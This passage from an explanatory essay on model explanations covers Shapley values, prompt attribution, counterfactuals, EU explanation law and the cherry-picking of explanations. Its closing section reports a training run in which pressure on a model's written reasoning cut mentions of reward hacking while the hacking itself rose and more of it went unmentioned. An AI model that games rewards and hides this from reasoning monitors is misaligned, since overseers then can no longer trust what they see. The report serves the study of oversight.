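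Conditional filling avoids those queries but needs an estimate of the distribution of the absent features given the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious estimate, which averages only over training rows that exactly match the case's known features, can fail badly. If each of the case's values is unique in the data, the first feature to become known identifies the row, so all features get equal shares, whatever the model. In a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, where the fitted model used three of ten features, the other seven also received non-zero shares, and adding a tiny amount of noise would have made all ten shares equal. Averaging over similar rows helps, but the shares then depend on how similar the rows have to be. Aas and colleagues use smoother estimates, such as a fitted multivariate normal distribution, which work better but add modelling assumptions to the explanation.

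Conditional values depend only on the model's output for cases that can occur. Suppose that everyone in group 0 lived in a favoured area and nobody in group 1 did. The formulas I + 2Z and I + 2(1 − A) would then give every real applicant the same score, so their conditional values would be identical, with −0.5 each for neighbourhood (Z) and group (A). The marginal values would differ, with −1 for neighbourhood under the first formula and −1 for group under the second. Conditional values therefore could not show whether the formula itself uses race.

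Sundararajan and Najmi also object to marginal averages. If f = x₁ + x₂ and the features are independent and each equal to 1 or 2, a case with both at 2 can get unequal shares, even though the formula treats the features alike, because 2 may be common for one feature and rare for the other. They prefer to compare the case with a single baseline case, a method they call Baseline Shapley, and they prove a uniqueness result for it. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with the unequal shares, since a value further from its average does more to explain why the prediction is unusual. This seems right if the question is about departures from the average, but a baseline is more natural if the user has a particular comparison in mind.

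Chen and colleagues argue that both kinds of filling are legitimate for different purposes, and ran an experiment for each:

- For loans from the site LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value in a model of default, then set the top features to their averages one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.
- For gene activity in leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso model. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

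The result of the loan experiment is nearly true by construction. The model was linear on the log-odds scale, where a feature's marginal share is its coefficient times its distance from the average. That is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature is set to its average. The gene experiment is more informative, but the advantage came partly from the lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Chen and colleagues note that an elastic net, a regression method more common in that field, already spreads weight across such groups, so marginal values of this better model provide some of the same benefit.

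Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal values. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal point of view, while *shapr* warns that marginal values mislead when features are highly dependent. Another family of methods, including the one in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), uses a causal graph. In practice, the choice often depends on the software. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP usually compute marginal values. TreeSHAP also has a "path-dependent" setting, which weights each branch by the number of training cases that went down it. This setting partly accounts for correlation, but Aas and colleagues found that it can estimate conditional values very inaccurately, and it still gives zero to any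 feature on which no tree splits.

Marginal values are better for finding out whether and how strongly a formula uses an input, provided that the model gives sensible outputs on the mixed rows. Conditional values suit someone who wants to know what each piece of information reveals about the likely score. A reader who sees only the word "SHAP" cannot tell which kind of values was computed.

### Attribution over prompts

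For a large language model, the features are the words, sentences or documents in the prompt. The output is text rather than a number, so researchers usually define v(S) as the log-probability the model assigns to its original answer after they remove everything outside S. LIME works here with almost no changes. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes random sets of passages and fits a sparse linear surrogate to the log-odds of the answer. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of conversations with AI agents, runs ContextCite with only 64 altered prompts per explanation and keeps each passage with probability one half.

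Leave-one-out is simpler still. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to the model are enough to approximate the leave-one-out values of all passages at once. But leave-one-out doesn't account for redundancy. If two documents both contain the answer, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although each has a Shapley value of one half.

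Giving each word a single score can hide how words work together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, and miss that their combination is what makes the sentence positive. In an idealised version, the sentiment is +1 if both words are present or both are missing, and −1 if only one is present. Adding either word first lowers the score by 2, and adding it second raises the score by 2, so both Shapley values are zero, even though deleting either word turns praise into criticism.

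SPEX looks for such interactions by writing the output as

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

where T runs over all sets of words and F(T) is the strength of the joint effect of the words in T. In the idealised example, F is 1 for the pair and 0 for everything else. A prompt with 1,000 words has far too many sets to check, but only a few usually matter. Kang and colleagues choose which words to hide using patterns from error-correcting codes, so that the important sets can be worked out from the outputs in much the way a receiver reconstructs a garbled message. For inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences, the resulting surrogate predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than methods without interactions. It can fail if many interactions matter at once.

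They also gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever would only risk straining a muscle. 92.1% of the time, the model wrongly rejected the statement that one should not pull the lever. Ordinary SHAP values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar form of the puzzle. That reading is plausible, but this one example does not test it.

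With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold. The paper observes that when a large set of words has a joint effect, its smaller subsets usually have one too. For the strongest effects, on average more than 80% of the subsets with one word fewer were also among the strongest. Boosted trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them on at most a few thousand masked prompts and extracts the interactions from them. About 200 terms were enough to keep the accuracy of the full surrogate. Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP values predict the outputs for randomly masked prompts worse than a constant would. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because the Shapley kernel gives most weight to nearly empty and nearly complete prompts, while random masking mostly produces half-empty ones.

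Errors in the trees carry over to explanations computed from them, so Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, add an estimate of those errors as a correction. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX and the main regression-based alternative across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. The correction helps for single features, but for interactions it can add more noise than it removes, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) reduces model calls further by training a network on precomputed Shapley estimates for models that take images and text. The network then predicts the values for a new input directly.

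These methods still have to fill in what they remove. Deleting a word leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and a mask symbol may be rare in the model's training data, so the dispute over impossible rows also applies to prompts. Tokengeist leaves the text in place and blocks the model's attention to it, which requires access to the model's internals.

Unlike classifiers, language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the effect on attributions for 120 factual questions, using a gradient-based method on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. The question also had an indirect influence, because the earlier output was a response to it, so its 25% share does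 not show that it hardly mattered. Nguyen gives the example of a summary with an invented fact. Even if attribution falls mostly on the preceding words of the summary, the source document may still have contributed to the error.

Nguyen recommends that anyone reporting an attribution state which output the attribution explains, what stays fixed and which tokens can receive a share. If only prompt tokens can receive a share and the earlier output stays fixed, the two no longer compete for shares, but the attribution leaves out the prompt's indirect influence through that output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) includes this indirect influence by tracing back from each token through all the tokens before it to the prompt.

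Companies do not always give users the probabilities these methods need. Users can instead run the attribution on an open model that gives similar answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that, on yes-or-no reading questions, pairs of models had less similar attributions than answers. The agreement score for attributions was 0.451 when whole sentences were removed and 0.168 when single words were removed. Removing the same text affected the models with similar strength but often in different directions, so an open model can predict a closed model's answers well and still misidentify the words that produced them.

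## Counterfactual explanations

The rejected applicant's marginal SHAP values are −0.5 for income and −1 for neighbourhood. They account for the score of 2.5 but do not show what would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the case that receives a different decision, such as "With an income of 4 instead of 2.5, you would have got the loan."

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand an automated decision that affects them, find grounds to contest it, and see what would bring a better result under the current model. People do not have to understand how the model works internally, and anyone who can query the model can check an explanation with one query.

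### Finding the closest changed case

For the lending model, the search for a changed case x′ near the applicant x is

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 4

where d is a distance. Wachter and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty, which lets them use the same optimisers that train neural networks:

argmin over x′ max over λ of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target output is y′, and λ is the weight on missing it. The algorithm finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Suppose that only income can change and that d is the size of the change. With λ = 1, the best increase in income is 1, which brings the score only to 3.5. With λ = 10, the best increase is 1.45, which brings the score to 3.95. The squared term also penalises scores above the target, so a changed case with Z = 1 would also have its income cut to 2.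 For a decision with a threshold, it makes more sense to penalise only scores below the target.

Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k's values from their own median. A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely.

The applicant could be approved by raising income to 4, which gives a score of exactly 4, or by changing the neighbourhood flag, which gives 4.5. The flag is 1 for half of all applicants, so its median is 0.5, its MAD is 0.5, and changing it costs 2. If the MAD of income is 1, the raise costs 1.5 and is the closest counterfactual. If the MAD of income is 0.5, the raise costs 3 and the flag is closer. The closest counterfactual can therefore change with the spread of incomes among other applicants, even though the model and the applicant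 stay the same. (If the two flag values were not equally common, the MAD would be 0 and the analyst would need another scale.)

The form of the distance also affects how many features change. If the search treats Z as a continuous number and d is the sum of squared changes, the solution is an income of 2.8 and a neighbourhood of 0.6. If d is the sum of absolute changes, income stays the same and the neighbourhood becomes 0.75. Changing one feature makes the explanation easier to read, but no applicant has a neighbourhood of 0.75. The analyst has to run the search with Z fixed at 0 and again at 1, and keep the closer result.

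Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answers included race values of 0.3 and −1.0. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 led to impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The MAD-weighted distance left the students' grades unchanged and gave realistic exam scores. For one black student, the explanation was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

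| Property | Requirement | How it enters the search |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | the decision changes | constraint on f(x′), or a penalty with weight λ |
| Closeness | the changed case resembles the original | the distance d |
| Sparsity | few features change | absolute differences in d, or a charge per changed feature |
| Plausibility | the changed case could occur | limits on values, or a penalty for being far from real cases |
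| Actionability | the person could make the change | fixed features, one-way changes, higher costs for harder changes |

For a diabetes classifier, Wachter and colleagues kept every variable within its range in the training data. These limits still allow impossible combinations of values. It is harder to specify which counterfactuals are actionable, because that depends on what a particular person can do, which data on past cases do not record. Several valid counterfactuals usually remain, and whoever chooses among them partly controls the explanation.

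### Adversarial examples and causal counterfactuals

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model predict wrongly, such as a photograph with imperceptible changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues note that finding the smallest such change is the same optimisation problem as finding a counterfactual explanation, although adversarial methods usually make tiny changes to many variables. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, describes adversarial examples as counterfactuals that change the prediction but not the true value of the target.

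By that definition, changing the applicant's neighbourhood can produce an adversarial example. Under the repayment rates in the first section, 70% of group 1 repay wherever they live. An applicant who gives a false address or really moves scores 4.5 but is no more likely to repay.

Wachter and colleagues keep all the other inputs constant, whereas a causal counterfactual includes the effects of the change on the same person's other variables. The analyst infers the person's background variables from the observed facts, changes one variable, and recomputes the rest. The applicant belongs to group 1 and has Z = 0, so U₂ must be above 0.2, while a member of group 0 has Z = 1 whenever U₂ is at most 0.8. The probability that this applicant would have lived in a favoured area as a member of group 0 is therefore (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 75%, and in that case the score would have been 4.5. A counterfactual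 explanation cannot show this, because A is not an input.

Wachter and colleagues accept that treating the inputs as independent is naive, but give two reasons for doing so. First, these explanations can help find errors in the data. If a clerk typed an income of 2.5 instead of 4, correcting it changes nothing else about the applicant, so it is right to change only that input. They also think it would be extremely hard for companies to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. The first reason is convincing for contesting a record, but it doesn't apply to advice about what to do next.

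### Recourse

Algorithmic recourse means giving people actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in 2021 that this requires a search over actions instead of changed inputs:

minimise cost(a) over feasible actions a, subject to f(x after do(a)) ≥ 4

The term "x after do(a)" is the causal counterfactual, in which the action also affects other features. A change that flips the model's prediction can be bad advice for several reasons.

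The change described in a counterfactual explanation may be impossible. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, gives the example of a 25-year-old who would have got a loan if she had been six years younger. The explanation is correct about the model, but she cannot act on it.

Changing one feature may also change others. Suppose the applicant would lose a nearby job by moving to a favoured area, reducing income by 1. The new score would be 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and the lender would refuse again. Such effects can also help the applicant. If the applicant would move to a favoured area once income reached 3, a raise of 0.5 would bring the score to 5. Following the advice to reach an income of 4 would then require three times the necessary raise. A mistake in the causal equations for the features can therefore make the recommended action fail.

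Finally, the action may leave the real outcome untouched. One woman in the diabetes data would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. It does not follow that bringing her insulin to that level would change her risk of diabetes. König and colleagues, whose paper is part of Freiesleben's thesis, argue that recourse should improve a person's qualification instead of helping them game the predictor. In the lending case, the constraint becomes

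P(repays | do(a)) ≥ γ

where γ is the required probability of repayment. Moving house fails this test for any γ above 0.7.

An applicant who only wants the loan may reasonably object that the lender's rule is what matters, but that rule may change before the applicant has finished following advice to move. If many people moved to get loans, neighbourhood would predict repayment less well, and the lender would probably retrain the model.

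### Do counterfactuals give causal understanding?

Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether a counterfactual explains why the model made its decision. A 2022 review by Chou and colleagues argued that this was unclear because nobody had tested the approach against a definition of causation. Baron tests it against the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while the other variables stay fixed. Baron's variables are the model's inputs and output, so the causes in question are those of the decision, not of repayment.

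A valid counterfactual that changes one input meets this definition. Raising income to 4 while keeping neighbourhood fixed changes the decision, so income is a cause of the rejection. When several inputs have to change together, Baron treats them as one combined variable and calls each input part of a cause. Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations always provide some genuine causal information.

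As worded, though, the definition of a part of a cause is too broad. If the lender's software passes A to the model, raising income to 4 while changing A still reverses the decision, so A would count as part of a cause even though the formula doesn't use it. The definition should also require that no smaller set of the same changes would reverse the decision. The closest counterfactual meets this condition, because undoing an unnecessary change would bring the case closer to the original.

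Choosing the closest counterfactual can also leave causes out of the explanation. If the MAD of income is 1, the applicant hears only about income, although neighbourhood is a cause by the same definition. Baron describes a dishonest bank that designs its distance measure so that a change of race counts as larger than any other change, which keeps race out of every explanation. Actionability rules can have the same effect without dishonesty, because they exclude changes that nobody can make. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

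Baron proposes giving people two lists, one of all the causes, alone and in combination, and one of practical changes. The first could require a lot of computation, since twenty inputs have 1,048,575 possible combinations, each with many values to try. Baron leaves open whether this is feasible. Baron's argument resolves Chou and colleagues' doubt as far as the model is concerned. But it doesn't rank the causes, so someone who wants to know the main reason for a decision would still need something like an attribution score.

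### The legal right to an explanation

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation. They recommended counterfactuals partly because companies could provide them without disclosing their algorithms. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

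The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The court had already held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

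The court found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025).

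The judgment also allows, but does not require, something close to a counterfactual explanation. The Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A single closest counterfactual may not meet the judgment's other requirements. If the lending applicant hears only that an income of 4 would have been enough, they do not learn that the lender used their address.

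Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes credit scoring, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require that software make the decision alone, so it can also cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

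The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date and 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems. The July 2026 amending regulation, in the Council of the EU's text (2026), postpones only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is outside that chapter and has no date of its own, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026.

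A lender could dispute this, because the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems in use before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to public authorities. An unchanged credit model could therefore stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates and already applies to fully automated decisions.

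## What it means to control an explanation

European law requires explanations to be clear but leaves companies considerable freedom to choose what to explain and how. An explanation can be "controlled" in one of several senses without being controlled in the others. An analyst may limit its size, choose which inputs to hold constant, or bound its error. An interested party may also pick the explanation that suits it best.

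### Limits on form

LIME's limit of K features is a control on form, and so is a limit on the number of conditions in a rule. A shorter explanation usually matches the model less well. Suppose that incomes in the lending example follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. An exact rule for the lender's decisions has three conditions: approve if income is at least 4, or if Z = 1 and income is at least 2. A surrogate with one feature loses accuracy:

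| Surrogate for the score | Variance of scores explained | Decisions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2Z | 50% | 84% |
| I + 1 | 50% | 66% |
| I + 2Z | 100% | 100% |

The one-feature surrogates approximate the model's scores equally well, but the one that uses neighbourhood reproduces far more of its decisions. No other income cut-off would reproduce more than 66% of them. How much accuracy a simpler explanation loses therefore depends on whether the user cares about the score or the decision.

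In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021), the user sets upper limits on error, complexity and irrelevance, and any explanation within all three limits is satisfactory. Sometimes no explanation meets all three. For example, no explanation of the lending model uses only one feature and gets at most 10% of decisions wrong.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, put accuracy first. Their surrogate must agree with the black box on every recorded observation, and its maintainers must revise it whenever a new observation disagrees. Compactness is only a practical reason to prefer one such surrogate over another. Müller and colleagues accept that perfect agreement so far doesn't guarantee agreement on new cases. For example, if the record contains nobody with Z = 0 and an income of 4 or more, the rule "approve if Z = 1 and income is at least 2" fits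 the record perfectly but fails on the first such applicant.

Users can also specify which features an explanation may vary. Kovvuri, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Understanding the Influence of Controllable Factors with a Feature Attribution Algorithm*, propose a method called CAFA, in which the user marks each feature as controllable or uncontrollable. It then works as follows:

1. Generate random cases near the one to explain, changing only the controllable features.
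2. Query the model on them until each class has at least K cases, and keep K from each.
3. Train a second, accurate model on these cases.
4. Compute SHAP values for the second model on all of them, and average the results.

Kovvuri and colleagues tried CAFA on one lung cancer patient and one breast cancer patient. Uncontrollable features such as age received zero, and the values for the other features correlated with ordinary SHAP values at 0.96 and 0.99. CAFA gives uncontrollable features zero because it never varies them, so a zero doesn't mean that the model ignores age. If the rejected loan applicant marked neighbourhood as uncontrollable, CAFA would give it zero, although neighbourhood accounts for −1 of the −1.5 in the marginal SHAP values.

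The method also relies on the user to label which features are controllable. Kovvuri and colleagues include tumour size, and even which breast has the tumour. CAFA is more convincing in their study of Covid restrictions in 12 UK regions. SHAP ranked the number of daily infections among the five strongest influences on predictions of whether the epidemic was growing. When CAFA held infection counts and weather fixed, the top five were all restrictions, mostly on cafés and pubs. This list is more useful to a government, but it describes a classifier's predictions, not what the restrictions achieved. Kovvuri (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence across Domains*, adds a neural network that keeps the generated cases close to the data distribution.

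Fixing features can make a counterfactual search fail. *GradCFA* (2026) reports that fixing either of the two most influential features in a fetal health dataset prevented the algorithm from finding successful counterfactuals. In credit data, fixing debt, the least influential feature, made little difference.

### Inputs held constant

"Controlled" can also be meant as in a controlled experiment, where everything except the factor of interest stays the same. For example, the effect of group on the lending score is 0 if neighbourhood stays fixed and 1.2 on average if it responds, so a statement about that effect is incomplete without specifying whether neighbourhood is fixed. Intermediate choices, such as partially controlled dependence plots, fix some features and let others respond. Choosing among these options requires a causal graph, but shortening an explanation does not.

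### Variation between runs

LIME and most practical versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs on the same case can give different answers. For the lending model, the analyst estimates marginal SHAP values by comparing the applicant with randomly drawn background rows. A row with Z = 0 gives a neighbourhood contribution of 0, and a row with Z = 1 gives −2. The contributions average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate from n rows has a standard error of 1/√n. The estimate for income has the same standard error around its true value of −0.5.

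With ten background rows, about 13% of runs would wrongly show that income counted against the applicant more than neighbourhood did. With 100 rows, fewer than 0.1% would. Reusing the same ten rows would make all runs agree, but they would share the same error, so agreement between runs is not enough to show that an explanation is accurate.

A 95% confidence interval for either value is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96/√n. An analyst who wants a margin of 0.1 needs 385 rows. When the standard deviation is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from the sample and keep drawing rows until the interval is narrow enough.

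It is riskier to stop as soon as one feature appears significantly more important than another. If two features have equal values, checking a 95% interval for their difference at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of declaring them different at least once. Stopping this way requires wider intervals that allow for repeated checks.

Because the lending formula is linear, LIME gives the same coefficients for it in every run. When the model is curved, the fitted line depends on how widely the samples are spread and on which samples are drawn. For f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0, the slope was −2.25 when the samples had a standard deviation s of 0.5, and 9 when s was 2. With N samples, the standard error of the slope is roughly 6.5s²/√N, so with 100 samples it is 0.16 for s = 0.5 and 2.6 for s = 2.

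More samples would make both slopes more precise but would not reduce the difference between them. A confidence interval for a LIME coefficient accounts for random sampling but not for the choice of neighborhood width. Reporting the coefficient at several widths would show how much it depends on that choice, whereas a narrow confidence interval at a single width could give false confidence.

### False discoveries

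Analysts often test many features to find out which ones help predict the target. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 features add information about the target, and that a test detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds 80 relevant features and 45 irrelevant ones, so 36% of its discoveries are false. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this share:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

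where R is the number of discoveries and V the number of false ones.

One way to limit the rate is to give the model fake features for comparison. Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced these *knockoffs* in 2015. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, give the two conditions for knockoffs. Swapping any set of real features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the knockoffs must contain no information about the target that the real features lack. A knockoff therefore has the same correlations with the other features as the original but doesn't improve prediction once the real features are known.

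In the original knockoff filter, the analyst trains a model on both real features and knockoffs and subtracts each knockoff's importance from that of its original. For an irrelevant feature, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The analyst can therefore count the features that score below their knockoffs by at least some margin to estimate how many irrelevant features score above theirs by at least that much. If 40 features score above their knockoffs by the margin or more and 3 score below, the standard estimate of the false discovery rate is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%. The added 1 is a safety correction. It means that a 10% target requires at least ten discoveries, so the filter is no use for a model with only two features.

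Watson and Wright's alternative, the conditional predictive impact (CPI), tests each feature or group of features separately:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Generate knockoffs for the features under test.
3. For each case outside the training data, compute the loss with the knockoff values and subtract the loss with the real values. Call the result Δᵢ.
4. Average the Δᵢ to get the CPI.
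5. Divide the CPI by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the Δᵢ, and apply a one-sided t-test.

In the lending example, a knockoff for Z is a fresh draw from the applicant's own group. If the true outcome equals the score and the loss is squared error, the CPI of Z is therefore 1.28, the same as the importance from shuffling Z within groups. With 100 cases, the test also gives a standard error of about 0.19 and a one-sided 95% confidence interval that starts at about 0.97. The CPI of A is exactly 0 because the model does not use A.

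Analysts can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to handle many tests at once. With m features and a target of 5%, it sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/m. The k features with the smallest p-values are the discoveries. Suppose the six smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for these six are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, so the first four features are discoveries, although six have p-values below 0.05.

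Watson and Wright used this combination to find which of 2,609 sets of genes help a random forest recognise an aggressive type of breast cancer. They found 660 at a 5% target, so about 33 of these should be false. Two established methods found 137 and 74 at the same target, but the larger number doesn't by itself show that the CPI is better. The 660 included 24 of the 73 gene sets explicitly derived from breast cancer. That is 33%, compared with 25% of all the gene sets, so the expected sets were only modestly more likely to be found.

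The figure of 33 also depends on good knockoffs. The ones used here reproduced only the means and covariances of 13,064 genes, estimated from 94 tissue samples. Watson and Wright warn that the CPI does not generally control false positives when the knockoffs are poor, and cite a proof that no efficient method can generate good knockoffs for every distribution. Benjamini–Hochberg is also guaranteed to control the false discovery rate only under certain kinds of dependence between tests, and gene sets can overlap, which can make their tests dependent.

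The evidence from simulations is stronger, because the relevant features are known. In 10,000 simulated datasets with ten correlated features, the CPI kept false positives at the intended 5% with four types of model. It detected nearly all the real effects on continuous outcomes, except when a linear model had to learn a nonlinear relationship. In a comparison with the knockoff filter, using 1,000 features and a 10% target, both methods generally kept to the target. The CPI found more of the relevant features than the knockoff filter when the features were independent, and fewer when they were strongly correlated.

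A CPI result also depends on the model. In the Boston house price data, the share of older homes significantly improved the predictions of a support vector machine but not those of a linear regression. A feature can therefore have a non-significant CPI even when it contains useful information, because the model failed to use it.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

None of these error bounds prevents a company from computing several explanations and reporting only the most flattering. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant whose lender tells her she needed a higher income and two more years of work. The lender claims to prefer explanations with fewer changes, but it does not mention that she would also have got the loan if only her sex had been different.

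Their definition starts from a specification, which consists of the models F, the explanation methods M and a utility function u that ranks explanations, for instance by closeness. The possible explanations for a case x are

E(x) = {m(f, x) : f in F, m in M}

An explanation is cherry-picked if another member of E(x) ranks higher under u. This definition assumes that the specification is sound and that nobody chose it with the results in mind. It is little help against a lender that decides in advance never to mention race, because that lender is following its own ranking. A critic would have to argue that the ranking is unsound, and Hinns and colleagues leave that judgment to each field.

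A lender can also look at the explanations first and then choose a ranking that puts the one it prefers first. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. It would be easy in the lending example, where incomes are normally distributed with a median absolute deviation (MAD) of about 0.67. If the lender scales distances by the MAD, raising income to 4 is a distance of 2.2 and changing the neighbourhood flag is a distance of 2, so the closest counterfactual changes the neighbourhood. If it scales them by the standard deviation, the distances are 1.5 and 2, so the closest counterfactual changes income. Both scales are reasonable, so a lender that would rather not talk about neighbourhoods can defend using the standard deviation.

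How much an outsider can detect depends on their access. With the code, data and random seeds, an auditor can rerun the procedure and look for a better explanation. Hinns and colleagues did this with census data and a provider that secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by closeness, the deception was visible in the first ten cases. When it claimed to rank them by the number of changed features, many explanations tied, so nothing looked wrong in those ten cases, but eight of the first 100 revealed the deception.

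If the random seeds are missing, ordinary variation between runs can hide cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the explanations from the run with the ban changed fewer features on average. The search method stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so a smaller search space sometimes leads it to a better one. Quality scores are therefore a poor test for cherry-picking.

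People who see only the explanations can rarely prove anything. One exception is when the explanations, taken together, are too complicated for the kind of model the company claims to use. An auditor with full access can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but not that the company ran nothing else.

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the choice beforehand by fixing seeds, publishing settings and adopting common standards for each industry. This seems right, although a standard can favour the companies that help to write it. The maintained record that Müller and colleagues propose would also help, but only if the company cannot decide which observations to leave out. Its documentation is meant to let outsiders check how the surrogate was built.

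### Training on explanations

A developer can also influence explanations during training by rewarding the model for acceptable ones. This can improve the explanation without improving the model's behaviour. Suppose once more that everyone in group 0 lives in a favoured area and nobody in group 1 does, so that I + 2Z and I + 2(1 − A) give every applicant the same score. A penalty on the marginal SHAP value of A would steer training towards I + 2Z. The attribution to group membership would disappear, but every applicant would get the same decision as before.

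Something similar can happen with language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text, called the chain of thought, as the model's working. It isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation, because it comes before the answer, but developers read it for the same purpose. For example, they check it for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

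Google measured how a model's hacking changed during a training run that put direct pressure on its written reasoning. The case is part of the safety work that Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model:

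| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring the run by searching for those terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of its frequency, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned openly fell only from 89 to about 80, so most of the fall in hacking-related terms must have come from reasoning that used fewer such words, not from fewer openly mentioned hacks.

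In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from a single comparison. It does not show that the pressure also caused the increase in hacking.

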